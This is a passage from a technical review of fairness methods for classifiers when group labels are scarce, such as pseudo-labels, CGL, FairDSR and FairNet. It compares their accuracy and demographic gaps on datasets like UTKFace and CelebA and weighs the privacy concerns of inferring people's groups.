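A developer could also leave out the uncertain examples. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) does this with a method called FairDSR. The method assumes two datasets with the same features, one with target labels but no group labels, and a smaller one with group labels. In most of the paper's experiments, the smaller dataset is 20 percent of the data.

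FairDSR focuses mainly on measuring uncertainty. It uses two copies of the group classifier, a *student* and a *teacher*. The student learns from the group-labelled examples in the usual way. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, updated after each step by combining 99 percent of the teacher's old weights with 1 percent of the student's current weights. This smooths out noise from individual training steps.

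The teacher then predicts the group of each example several times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. (The technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.) If the average probability of group a over these runs is p(a), the uncertainty is the entropy

u = − Σ p(a) log p(a)

With two groups, the uncertainty u ranges from 0, when the prediction is certain, to 0.69, when both groups are equally likely. A second loss term pulls the student's output towards the teacher's on all examples with uncertainty below a limit R, including those without a group label. On the Adult data, this term lowered the mean uncertainty from about 0.19 to 0.15.

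In the second stage, the developer keeps only the examples with u at or below a threshold H and trains the main classifier on them with a fairness constraint, using the predicted groups. Kenfack and colleagues tuned H for each dataset. On Adult the best value was 0.30, which requires an average probability of at least about 0.91 for the more likely sex. The best value was 0.66 on LSAC, a dataset of law school records used to predict who passes the bar exam. That threshold requires an average probability of only about 0.63, but a stricter one would have removed most of the data.

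However, dropping an example also discards its target label. The lender would again lose known repayments, as in labelled-only training, though perhaps far fewer. A weighted variant of FairDSR keeps every example and gives the uncertain ones less weight in the fairness constraint. It preserved accuracy better but usually left a larger gap between groups.

Kenfack and colleagues justify dropping people by hypothesizing that a model can hardly discriminate against someone whose group does not show in the features, so applying a fairness constraint to that person lowers accuracy for little benefit. In five datasets, they compared how predictable the group was with the gap between groups after training without a fairness constraint.

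| Dataset | Correct group predictions | Mean uncertainty | Demographic parity gap, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 0.15 | 18 points |
| CelebA | 83% | 0.21 | 17 points |
| COMPAS | 72% | 0.39 | 28 points |
| New Adult | 68% | 0.42 | 6 points |
| LSAC | 55% | 0.66 | 1.4 points |

Four of the five datasets fit the hypothesis, but COMPAS has the largest gap and only middling predictability. Five datasets with different tasks are weak evidence in any case, because the gap also depends on how the outcome differs between the groups.

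The choice of uncertainty measure also mattered. When Kenfack and colleagues used the confidence of a single network, as CGL does, the main classifier lost much more accuracy. They suspect that the network was often confident and wrong. Jung and colleagues' group classifier may have had the same fault. More than 65 percent of its predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and its training was not designed to make those confidences accurate. *Conformal prediction* worked nearly as well as dropout. It returns a set of possible groups with a guaranteed chance of containing the true one, and an example counted as certain if its set contained exactly one group.

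Pseudo-labels can also be selected with methods from semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled and many unlabelled examples. Jung and colleagues adapted one such method, UPS (uncertainty-aware pseudo-label selection), which repeatedly retrains the group classifier and discards examples with uncertain predictions. On UTKFace, losing the target labels of the discarded examples hurt accuracy, especially when only a small share of examples had group labels, and CGL mostly did better on both accuracy and fairness. The comparison used a reduced version of UPS because one component did not fit the fairness methods.

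### Averaging over the possible groups

All of these methods either assign each example to one group or leave it out. Jiang and colleagues object that when labels are scarce, turning predicted probabilities into a single group label makes the assignment depend partly on chance and discards the uncertainty. They instead keep the probabilities and average the fairness penalty over them.

Suppose the lender has 200 applicants. The first 100 each have a 60 percent chance of belonging to group 1, and the model gives each of them a 50 percent probability of approval. The other 100 each have a 10 percent chance of belonging to group 1 and an 80 percent probability of approval. Rounding the group probabilities puts the first 100 in group 1 and the rest in group 0, so the gap in approval between the groups is 30 points. Using the probabilities themselves instead, group 1 contains on average 60 of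 the first 100 applicants and 10 of the second, with a mean approval probability of 54.3 percent. Group 0 contains the other 40 and 90, with a mean of 70.8 percent, so the gap is 16.5 points. Rounding nearly doubles the gap because it makes the groups look more separate than they are.

If the probabilities are accurate, 16.5 points is the right answer for demographic parity, because the classifier uses only the application form and so treats people with identical forms the same, whatever their group. Equalized odds is harder because the probabilities would also have to take repayment into account. If the group classifier is overconfident, its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, and averaging them gives a result closer to the one from rounding.

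For more complicated penalties there is no such simple sum. Jiang and colleagues therefore draw a group for every person at random from that person's own probabilities, calculate the penalty, and repeat. CGL instead makes one draw per uncertain example, from the mix of groups in the whole class. For a penalty between 0 and 1, their bound requires about 18,400 draws to be 95 percent sure of an error below 0.01. Jiang and colleagues used 100, which guarantees only an error below 0.14 at the same confidence, and still outperformed the methods they compared theirs with. The bound covers the worst case, and in practice the draws differ much less because each averages over thousands of people.

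### Why the penalty must not change the guesses

Jiang and colleagues train the group classifier and the main classifier together as parts of one network, so that both can use the same features. The fairness penalty depends on the guessed groups as well as the approvals, so training can lower it by changing the guesses instead of the approvals. In the example above, training could give all 200 applicants the same 35 percent chance of belonging to group 1. The mean approval probability would then be 65 percent in both groups and the penalty would be zero, although no applicant would be treated any differently.

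*Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, gives another example of this danger, in which a jointly trained model relabels a man with a favourable outcome as a woman because that narrows the measured difference.

Both papers remedy this by stopping the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The training procedure treats the guessed groups as fixed numbers when it calculates the gradient of the fairness penalty, so it can lower the penalty only by changing the predictions. The group classifier still learns from the real group labels. In a shared network, the penalty still alters the shared layers through the approvals, and the guesses can shift as a side effect, but they are no longer pushed in the direction that hides the gap.

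Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without the stop. It did worse in most settings, but sometimes did better when few group labels were missing. That makes sense, since there are then fewer guesses to distort.

Plain pseudo-labelling, CGL and FairDSR avoid the problem by finishing the group classifier before fairness training begins. Jiang and colleagues consider this second best, because the two tasks can no longer share what is learned about the features. But a finished group classifier suits developers who want something simple and easy to check, because they can measure its accuracy once and know that it will not change.

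### Adaptation, paired images and networks of people

FairDA, which Yueqing Liang and three co-authors introduced in 2023, uses the few group labels less directly. It borrows from domain adaptation, the problem of transferring a model from one population to another. It treats examples with and without group labels as two populations, and uses adversarial training to transfer group information from the first to the second. This should help most when the people who disclose their group differ from those who don't. If the labels are missing at random, the two populations differ only by chance, so there is little to adapt.

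With images, a developer can change the group instead of guessing it. *Fairness-Aware Contrastive Learning with Partially Annotated Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) generates a partner for every image that shares all its visual information except the sensitive attribute. Contrastive learning then trains the model to represent the two images similarly, so its representations depend less on the attribute. The method needs no target labels, which makes it suitable for learning general-purpose image features. But it relies heavily on the image generator. If the generator changes a person's apparent age along with their gender, the model learns to ignore age too, which would badly hurt performance on a task like UTKFace's.

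Social networks can also help predict missing groups, because people often connect with others of the same group. Graph neural networks use these connections by combining each person's features with those of their contacts. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGLite, which trains such a network on the known group labels, freezes it, and enforces fairness more strongly on people whose group the network predicts with confidence. This is close to the weighted variant of FairDSR.

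FGLISA, a method by Wang, Yang and colleagues, splits the network's internal variables into a part related to the sensitive group and a part unrelated to it, and penalizes any dependence between the two. It then predicts missing groups from the related part only. On three datasets, demographic parity gaps were 7.5 to 11.7 points with a plain graph network and 1.6 to 5.8 points with FGLISA, which was 0.4 to 2.3 points less accurate. Predicting the missing groups does not always help, however. FairGNN, an older method that also predicts them, was less accurate and slightly less fair than the plain network on the credit dataset.

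### How good are the guesses?

Jung and colleagues report the accuracy of their group classifier on UTKFace at four group-label ratios. The last column below combines their figures for plain pseudo-labels with the share of examples that lack a group label.

| Group-label ratio | Correct pseudo-labels | Correct labels with CGL's random draws | Wrong group labels in the full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
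| 80% | 87.9% | 87.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 85.8% | 7% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 13% |
| 10% | 77.7% | 75.2% | 20% |

The accuracy of the guesses falls by only ten points when the number of labels falls to an eighth, so even a small set of labels is useful for guessing the rest. But the fairness method uses the real and guessed labels together, and their combined quality, shown in the last column, deteriorates much faster. Guesses make up only a fifth of the labels at a ratio of 80 percent but nine tenths at 10 percent, where one training example in five has the wrong ethnicity.

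CGL's draws make the labels slightly less accurate at every ratio, and by 2.5 points at the lowest ratio. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which set of labels will produce the fairer model. The low-confidence faces were mostly badly lit, turned away or of poor quality. People would also find them hard to classify, so more labels would be of limited help with them.

How well a group can be guessed depends mainly on the features. Kenfack and colleagues' 55 percent on law school records is barely better than a coin toss, and handling uncertainty differently cannot make up for information the features don't contain. Groups are far easier to guess from chest X-rays. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), whose *FairLLaVA* is a fairness method for models that write medical reports from images, took ready-made predictors of sex, race and age trained on two public X-ray collections and tested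 them on two others.

| Test collection | Sex (AUC) | Race (AUC) | Mean age error | Correct age group, of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.955 | 0.890 | 7.0 years | 73% |
| PadChest | 0.984 | not tested | 6.2 years | 80% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the predictor ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so an AUC of 0.89 for race does not mean that 89 percent of the patients get the right label. These predictors used no group labels from the hospitals on which Bhosale and colleagues tested them, so a developer could apply them at a group-label ratio of zero. They conclude that their method can still be used when labels are missing, but they did not report training it on the predicted groups, and good predictions alone don't show that the resulting model would be fair.

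### The objection that guessing is intrusive

Pseudo-labelling assigns a group even to people who may have withheld theirs on purpose, such as a borrower who leaves the ethnicity box empty. A more accurate group classifier leaves these people with less privacy. Kenfack and colleagues concede that inferring sensitive information raises ethical concerns and may meet legal restrictions, especially when people have chosen not to disclose it. A stored guess could fall under Article 9 of the GDPR just as a stated answer does. If the guess is wrong, the dataset also records something false about a person who never agreed to be asked.

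One reply is that the guess is used only to make the model fairer. It influences training, but no decision about the borrower depends on it directly, and the lender can delete it afterwards. Kenfack and colleagues insist that nobody should use their inferred groups for anything except measuring and reducing bias. But nothing in the method enforces this rule, and a lender that owns an accurate group classifier could run it on new applicants the next day. They also note that researchers in health care and finance have long estimated missing ethnicities to measure disparities. People might accept inference for that purpose, but the practice doesn't show that the people whose ethnicities were estimated did accept it.

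CGL protects only people whose group is uncertain, by storing a random group for them. People whose ethnicity is plain from their data have the most to lose from disclosure, but they keep a correct pseudo-label. Averaging over probabilities has the same weakness, because a stored probability of 99 percent reveals as much as a label.

Kenfack and colleagues offer a variant of FairDSR as a more principled answer. It reverses the selection by keeping only the examples whose group is hard to predict. The developer trains on these without a fairness penalty or the predicted groups. If the features don't reveal which group an example belongs to, the model has little opportunity to learn to treat the groups differently. With the dropout measure, this reduced the demographic parity gap on Adult from 17.1 to 10.6 points and accuracy from 85.1 to 82.5 percent. On COMPAS, the gap barely changed, from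 28.5 to 27.2 points.

In a test on Adult that used conformal prediction, training on only the uncertain examples gave a gap of 0.9 points, compared with 8 points for training on everyone. But accuracy fell from 82 to 77 percent. About 76 percent of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be almost as accurate and would have no gap. Much of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from the model having learned very little.

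The variant doesn't avoid the intrusion either, because the developer must first run the group classifier on everyone to find out whose group is hard to predict. Kenfack and colleagues add that an adversary might still reconstruct people's groups from the finished model, and that developers should check whether the selection leaves some group out of the training data. A lender that considers any guess unacceptable can still use the partial penalty, which relies only on the groups that borrowers stated themselves.

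## How do accuracy and group gaps change as labels fall from 100 to 10 percent?

Jung and colleagues used face images to compare the four methods described above (labelled-only training, random labels, pseudo-labels and CGL) as the share of examples with group labels fell. They were the first to measure the effects of this decline, and later studies have tested other methods and much lower shares.

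Jung and colleagues combined each strategy with three fairness methods, MFD, FairHSIC and LBC. The main classifier and the group classifier were both ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and each trained for 70 passes through the data. The results are averages of four runs on UTKFace and two on CelebA. At every ratio, the researchers retuned the strength of the fairness method, choosing the value that gave the smallest ΔM among models with at least 95 percent of plain training's accuracy.

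### Four groups and 20,813 faces

This table lists accuracy, then ΔM, for MFD on UTKFace (three age classes, four ethnic groups). Plain training has 80.3 percent accuracy and a ΔM of 39.0 points.

| Group-label ratio | Labelled-only | Random labels | Pseudo-labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.2 / 24.0 | 81.2 / 24.0 | 81.2 / 24.0 | 81.2 / 24.0 |
| 80% | 81.4 / 26.3 | 81.9 / 25.5 | 81.3 / 25.8 | 81.1 / 24.5 |
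| 50% | 80.6 / 26.8 | 82.3 / 29.3 | 80.8 / 27.5 | 81.4 / 24.3 |
| 25% | 78.7 / 32.5 | 81.9 / 36.5 | 80.5 / 32.8 | 81.9 / 26.3 |
| 10% | 73.9 / 36.0 | 82.0 / 37.3 | 79.2 / 35.8 | 82.2 / 27.3 |

Accuracy falls sharply only with labelled-only training, which has about 2,081 images left when 10 percent have group labels. The other strategies train on the age labels of all 20,813 images, and their accuracy stays no more than about two points below that of plain training. Missing group labels therefore need not reduce accuracy much, as long as the developer keeps the target labels.

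The reduction in the group gap is harder to preserve than accuracy. With all the group labels, MFD reduces ΔM by 15 points compared with plain training. With 50 percent of the labels, CGL keeps nearly all of this reduction and the other strategies keep between 65 and 82 percent of it. With 10 percent, CGL still keeps 78 percent of the reduction, but the others keep only 12 to 22 percent. Most of the loss occurs when fewer than 50 percent of the labels are available.

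At 10 percent, labelled-only training, random labels and pseudo-labels have almost the same ΔM, probably for different reasons. Labelled-only training has too few images to learn from. Random labels dilute the fairness penalty. Pseudo-labels keep the penalty strong, but about one in five ethnicity labels in the training set is wrong.

Even with full group labels, FairHSIC and LBC reduce the gap less than MFD does, so they have less of that reduction to lose as labels become scarcer. The next table compares the three methods on UTKFace, using figures from Jung and colleagues' supplement. In every row but the first, 10 percent of examples have group labels.

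| Strategy | MFD | FairHSIC | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All group labels | 81.2 / 24.0 | 81.9 / 30.5 | 79.4 / 33.5 |
| Labelled-only | 73.9 / 36.0 | 70.4 / 42.0 | 71.2 / 42.5 |
| Random labels | 82.0 / 37.3 | 81.7 / 36.5 | 81.3 / 40.8 |
| Pseudo-labels | 79.2 / 35.8 | 80.7 / 33.5 | 79.7 / 36.5 |
| CGL | 82.2 / 27.3 | 81.9 / 32.5 | 79.8 / 34.0 |

CGL has the smallest ΔM with all three methods. Its lead over pseudo-labels is 8.5 points with MFD, but only 1.0 point with FairHSIC and 2.5 points with LBC.

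### Is labelled-only training worse than plain training?

Jung and colleagues say that labelled-only training is less fair than plain training when few group labels are available. On UTKFace with 10 percent of group labels, this is true of FairHSIC and LBC, whose ΔM values of 42.0 and 42.5 exceed plain training's 39.0. MFD is fairer than plain training, with a ΔM of 36.0, but its accuracy is 6.4 points lower.

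All three methods do worse than plain training on ΔA, which averages the gap over the age classes. Plain training has a ΔA of 20.2. MFD is only about one point higher at 21.3, while LBC is at 24.7 and FairHSIC at 27.4.

The ΔM reported for labelled-only training at 10 percent is not necessarily the smallest gap it could reach, because of how the researchers chose settings. They required an accuracy of about 76.3 percent, and labelled-only training fell well short of that with every method. When no setting met the requirement, they reported the most accurate one they had tried, not the fairest. A stronger penalty might have produced a smaller gap at an even lower accuracy, but this would hardly make labelled-only training attractive, since it already loses 6 to 10 points of accuracy.

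### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Two runs with the same settings can differ because the starting weights and the order of the training images are random. On UTKFace, the standard deviation of ΔM between runs is usually 2 to 4 points, so two averages of four runs each must differ by roughly six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. In the comparisons below, a "clear" difference is one that exceeds 2.5 times its standard error.

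With MFD, no two strategies differ clearly in ΔM when 80 or 50 percent of examples have group labels. At 25 percent, CGL is clearly better than random labels, but its leads over pseudo-labels and labelled-only training are not quite clear. At 10 percent, CGL is clearly better than all three. Its ΔM rises from 24.0 with full labels to 27.3 at 10 percent, but this increase is within the noise.

With FairHSIC and LBC, CGL has no clear lead over pseudo-labels at any ratio. But across three methods and four ratios on UTKFace, CGL has the smaller ΔM in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests a real but modest advantage. These comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same images.

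Labelled-only and plain training differ by only 3.0 to 3.5 points of ΔM, and the paper gives no standard deviation for plain training, so the data don't establish which is fairer by this measure. The differences in accuracy are much more certain, because accuracy usually varies by less than one point between runs. At 10 percent labels, labelled-only training clearly loses accuracy with every method, and pseudo-labels are clearly less accurate than CGL with MFD, by three points.

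The test images add an error that doesn't show up in the spread between runs. Jung and colleagues' four-run averages of ΔM are all multiples of 0.25 points, as they would be with 100 test images per combination of ethnicity and age class. At 80 percent accuracy, the gap between two such cells has a standard error of 5.7 points. By the same calculation as for small training cells, a classifier with no true gap would show a ΔM of about 11 points on average.

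Every run uses the same test images, so repeating the training doesn't reduce this error. Part of it cancels when two strategies are compared on the same images, so the ranking of the strategies is more reliable than the absolute size of their gaps.

### Two groups and about 200,000 faces

On CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a person has blond hair, and the groups are men and women. Jung and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1 percent here because the task has only two groups and two outcomes. These are the results for MFD, again with accuracy first and ΔM second.

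| Group-label ratio | Labelled-only | Random labels | Pseudo-labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.1 / 8.3 | 90.1 / 8.3 | 90.1 / 8.3 | 90.1 / 8.3 |
| 25% | 89.0 / 7.8 | 89.0 / 20.0 | 90.5 / 9.4 | 89.9 / 8.1 |
| 10% | 89.0 / 5.8 | 87.7 / 26.7 | 90.7 / 10.3 | 90.9 / 7.2 |
| 5% | 87.5 / 6.7 | 87.8 / 27.2 | 90.6 / 9.2 | 90.5 / 7.8 |
| 1% | 82.5 / 15.6 | 86.7 / 31.7 | 90.6 / 11.4 | 90.1 / 10.8 |

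Labelled-only training, the worst choice overall on UTKFace, has the smallest gap here with 10 percent of labels. It is 1.9 points less accurate than CGL, and its ΔM is only 1.4 points lower. The published averages and standard deviations imply that its two runs had ΔM values of 5.0 and 6.7, against 6.7 and 7.8 for CGL. The spacing of the published values suggests that there are 180 test pictures for each combination of gender and hair colour, so the difference in ΔM amounts to two or three pictures, and the two strategies are best treated as tied on fairness.

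Random labels do far worse, with a ΔM of 26.7 at 10 percent. This strategy has the same real group labels as labelled-only training, so a lack of information can't explain the worse result. The likely cause is the dilution and extra noise described earlier, which a stronger penalty can't undo. On this dataset, a developer with 10 percent of the group labels would do much better to discard the pictures without group labels than to assign them random groups.

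CGL's advantage over plain pseudo-labels is also less consistent on CelebA. The next table gives ΔM for FairHSIC and LBC.

| Group-label ratio | FairHSIC, pseudo-labels | FairHSIC, CGL | LBC, pseudo-labels | LBC, CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.6 | 20.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| 10% | 13.6 | 17.2 | 26.1 | 17.5 |
| 5% | 20.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| 1% | 13.3 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 16.4 |

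With FairHSIC, pseudo-labels give a smaller gap than CGL at three of the four reduced ratios. But CGL's average of 17.2 at 10 percent comes from two runs with ΔM values of about 9 and 25, so it is weak evidence about which strategy is better. With LBC, CGL does better at all four ratios. The previous section gave a reason to expect little difference between the two strategies when there are only two groups.

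Several gaps are smaller with 1 percent of group labels than with all of them, but losing real group labels is unlikely to have made the classifier fairer. With only two runs, chance and the choice of settings are more plausible explanations, and either could also have produced differences of a few points elsewhere in the table.

### Why do the two datasets differ?

The most obvious difference between CelebA and UTKFace is the number of labelled images. Ten percent of CelebA's training set is about 16,000 images, nearly eight times as many as ten percent of UTKFace's. At a ratio of 1 percent, CelebA has about 1,600 labelled images, and labelled-only training behaves much as it does on UTKFace with 2,081. Compared with full labels, MFD loses 7.6 points of accuracy on CelebA and 7.3 on UTKFace, and ΔM rises substantially on both. For labelled-only training, the number of labelled images is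 a better guide to these changes than the ratio.

The labels also have fewer combinations of group and outcome to cover on CelebA, which has four (two groups and two outcomes), than on UTKFace, which has twelve. At 10 percent, each combination has an average of roughly 4,000 labeled pictures on CelebA and 173 on UTKFace. The average makes CelebA's coverage look somewhat better than it is, because blond men are much rarer than blond women.

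The group classifier has an easier task on CelebA, where it only has to separate men from women. On UTKFace, it mislabels 22 percent of the unlabelled faces at a ratio of 10 percent. Jung and colleagues blame these errors for the poor fairness of pseudo-labels on UTKFace, and regard the problem as especially severe with more than two groups. They don't report the classifier's accuracy on CelebA, but MFD with pseudo-labels still has a ΔM of only 11.4 there at a ratio of 1 percent, which suggests that few of the guesses were wrong.

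UTKFace and CelebA differ in all of these ways at once, so the experiments can't show how much each difference matters. Merging ethnic groups in UTKFace, or training on a small random part of CelebA, could test this.

### Adding faces that have no group labels

A developer may also have all the group labels for one dataset and want to add another that has none. Jung and colleagues tested this by adding 73,377 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with balanced attributes, to the 20,813 from UTKFace. They kept the added photographs' age labels and hid their ethnicity labels. They then used CGL, with a group classifier trained on UTKFace, to assign groups to the added photographs. The share of photographs with real group labels fell to 22 percent, although the number of those labels stayed the same.

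| Training data and method | Accuracy | ΔA | ΔM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, plain training | 80.29 | 20.17 | 39.00 |
| UTKFace, MFD | 83.46 | 16.67 | 25.00 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, plain training | 81.15 | 15.67 | 24.00 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, MFD with CGL | 84.38 | 13.00 | 19.50 |

In the table as published, the added photographs raise MFD's accuracy from 83.5 to 84.4 percent and reduce its ΔM from 25.0 to 19.5 points. However, the two middle rows seem to be swapped. The supplement gives 81.15, 15.67 and 24.00 for MFD on UTKFace with full group labels, and the table gives the same three figures for plain training on both datasets, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

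If the rows are swapped, MFD's accuracy improves by 3.2 points instead of 0.9, and its ΔM falls by 4.5 points instead of 5.5. The correction would also reverse a smaller finding by Jung and colleagues, that plain training on both datasets is fairer than MFD on UTKFace alone. MFD would instead be fairer by one point of ΔM.

On either reading, the extra photographs reduce plain training's ΔM from 39.0 to about 24 or 25 points without any fairness method. That is almost as large a reduction as MFD achieves with every UTKFace group label. FairFace's balance may account for part of it, since an ordinary collection of photographs would probably contain fewer people from the smaller groups. More examples with target labels can be a serious alternative to more group labels, at least when they come from the groups on which the model performs badly.

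The final row combines the benefits of more data, MFD and CGL. The experiment doesn't isolate CGL's contribution, because it didn't include runs with random labels or plain pseudo-labels on the added photographs.

### Keeping most of the benefit with 163 labels

Later research shows that the decline can be much slower than on UTKFace. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) reduced the share of CelebA examples with group labels to 0.1 percent. The method first trains an ordinary classifier, then uses the group labels to train a detector that recognizes minority-group members from the classifier's internal features. A small set of additional weights corrects the features of people the detector flags. Training moves these features towards the average for majority-group examples with the same target label, and away from the average for a different target label.

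The classifier predicts gender and blond hair defines the group, the reverse of the task that Jung and colleagues used. The equalized odds gap in the table averages the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, so it isn't comparable with ΔM.

| Group-label ratio | Labelled pictures | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 162,688 | 95.9 | 5.9 | 86.0 |
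| 50% | 81,344 | 95.9 | 6.3 | 85.7 |
| 10% | 16,269 | 95.8 | 6.4 | 85.5 |
| 1% | 1,627 | 95.7 | 6.5 | 84.7 |
| 0.1% | 163 | 95.7 | 7.3 | 81.9 |
| Plain training | none | 95.7 | 10.2 | 77.7 |

With all the group labels, FairNet narrows the gap by 4.3 points. It keeps 88 percent of that improvement with 10 percent of the labels and 67 percent with only 163 labelled pictures. The standard deviations are 0.1 to 0.5 points for FairNet and 0.7 for plain training, so even the smallest set of labels appears to give a real improvement. The results at 50, 10 and 1 percent are too close to rank. The paper's main comparison lists a gap of 5.6 points for a version with partial labels, smaller than the 5.9 reported here with all of them.

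Hair colour is probably easy to detect. With 163 labels, the detector found 76 percent of the blond people and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the others. With all the labels, it found 96 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent. An attribute that is harder to see, such as ethnicity on UTKFace, could need many more labels. Hair colour also isn't a protected characteristic, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can stop relying on a misleading visual cue when few examples are labelled for it.

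### When the benefit disappears early

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) reports both slow and very rapid declines as group labels become scarcer. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, here ten per class. The ordinary version matches the average features of the synthetic images to those of the real class, so the larger group dominates. The new method, COBRA, needs group labels because it averages each group's features separately before giving every group equal weight.

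The researchers kept 75, 50, 25, 10 or 5 percent of the group labels. To fill in the rest, they clustered the images by their raw pixels and gave each unlabelled image the most common known group in its cluster. The table shows ΔM, the largest difference in accuracy between groups within any target class.

| Known group labels | Coloured digits | Clothing on coloured backgrounds | Faces (BFFHQ) | Objects (CIFAR10-S) |
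|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.7 | 33.8 | 15.7 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 18.2 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 43.5 |
| 50% | 20.5 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 47.9 |
| 25% | 30.4 | 60.5 | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 53.6 |
| 5% | 54.7 | 81.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Ordinary distillation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.8 | 56.3 |

COBRA's fairness improvement shrinks faster on some datasets than on others as labels are removed. The loss is gradual on the digits and clothing images, where COBRA keeps 61 and 40 percent of its improvement, respectively, with 10 percent of the labels. Moslemi and colleagues observe that fairness on the clothing images deteriorates especially below 25 percent. The loss comes much earlier on the faces and objects, where about two thirds of the improvement is gone when 75 percent of the labels are known. These early losses are many times larger than the standard deviations of about two points.

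Accuracy follows a similar pattern. On the digits, it falls only from 94.1 percent with full labels to 92.4 percent when 10 percent of the examples have group labels. On the faces, it drops from 69.5 to 62.1 percent once a quarter of the labels are missing, below the 65.1 percent of ordinary distillation.

The clustering probably explains the contrast. The groups in the digit and clothing datasets are artificial colours, which affect the pixels directly, so clustering by pixel similarity can recover them. A person's demographic group has no such simple relation to the pixels of a photograph. In CIFAR10-S, the groups are colour and greyscale versions of everyday objects, and the clustering may put both versions together because their shapes and brightness are similar.

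Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers randomly replaced 20 percent of the group labels with wrong ones, the gap was 28.1 points on the faces and 31.5 on the objects. When they instead hid 25 percent of the labels and filled them in by cluster, the gaps were larger, at 34.6 and 43.5 points, even though at most 25 percent of the labels could have been wrong. Errors that follow an image's appearance apparently do more harm than random ones, as in the oracle experiment on UTKFace.

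The benefit can also shrink when missing group labels aren't guessed, as it did on CelebA in the partial-penalty test by Shkabrii and colleagues. On the same dataset, MFD with pseudo-labels and FairNet still worked well with group labels on only 1 percent of examples. The models in the three experiments predict different attributes, so their curves aren't directly comparable, but the results make it doubtful that fairness training always fails at the same share of labels.

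### Do missing labels change which method looks best?

A developer often wants to choose a method rather than predict its exact gap. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) studied this choice on four prediction tasks from US census data. The study compared plain training with four fairness methods, mostly using logistic regression. Tomar hid group labels from the training methods but kept all of them for evaluation, then checked whether the same method was still best.

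Hiding labels changed the winner in 37.3 percent of comparisons overall, and in 43.4 percent when the target ratio was 10 percent. Repeating the experiment with all the labels and a different random seed changed the winner in 53.8 percent. But the repeated experiments also drew different rows from the census data, which makes their results vary more, so comparing these rates doesn't separate the effect of missing labels from that of randomness in training.

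A ranking from one run is weak evidence for choosing a method, whether or not the group labels are complete. A developer with few labels would need to repeat the comparison with several random selections of people and several training seeds.

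## When does fairness for guessed groups mean fairness for real groups?

A lender that fills in 18,000 missing ethnicities with pseudo-labels can train its classifier until the guessed groups have equal approval rates, but the real groups' rates may still be unequal. Whether they are depends partly on how many guesses are wrong, but more on how the classifier treats the people whose ethnicity was guessed wrong.

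### When wrong guesses only shrink the gap

Write A for a borrower's real group, Â for the guess and Ŷ for the classifier's decision. Suppose that among people of the same real group, the decision is independent of the guess. The classifier then approves members of group 1 at one rate, μ1, whether the guess about them is right or wrong, and members of group 0 at another rate, μ0. Each guessed group is a mixture of the two real ones:

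P(Ŷ = 1 | Â = 1) = P(A = 1 | Â = 1) × μ1 + P(A = 0 | Â = 1) × μ0

P(Ŷ = 1 | Â = 0) = P(A = 1 | Â = 0) × μ1 + P(A = 0 | Â = 0) × μ0

Subtracting one line from the other gives

gap between guessed groups = (μ1 − μ0) × [ P(A = 1 | Â = 1) + P(A = 0 | Â = 0) − 1 ]

The term in brackets is the multiplier 1 − α − β that Lamy and colleagues found for misrecorded groups. If 80 percent of the guesses of group 1 and 75 percent of the guesses of group 0 are right, the multiplier is 0.55, and a true gap of 20 points appears as a guessed gap of 11 points. Unless the multiplier is zero, the guessed gap is zero exactly when the true gap is zero. For equalized odds, the same derivation applies separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted.

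The percentages in the bracket are shares of guesses that are right, which can be much lower than the share of a group that the group classifier labels correctly. Suppose it labels 90 percent of each group correctly, but only 100 of 1,000 borrowers belong to group 1. It then assigns 90 members of each group to group 1, so only half of its guesses of group 1 are right. The multiplier is 0.49, so even with a group classifier that is 90 percent accurate, the gap between the guessed groups is only about half the gap between the real groups.

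*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) describes an odd consequence of this proportionality, which Awasthi and four co-authors derived in 2021. For a fixed number of wrong guesses, the gap is estimated best when the groups' errors are most unequal. With two groups of 50 people and ten wrong guesses, the multiplier is 0.80 if each group has five errors and 0.83 if one group has all ten.

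### A gap of zero that hides 40 points

The formula fails without independence. Suppose there are 50 people from each real group, and the group classifier correctly identifies the group of 40 people from each. The main classifier approves 20 people in each guessed group.

| Approved | Guessed group 1 | Guessed group 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group 1 | 20 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 50 |
| Real group 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 10 of 50 |
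| Total | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40 of 100 |

The classifier approves the two guessed groups at equal rates, but it approves 60 percent of real group 1 and 20 percent of real group 0, a gap of 40 points. It approves all ten members of group 1 whom the group classifier mistook for group 0, and only half of the other 40.

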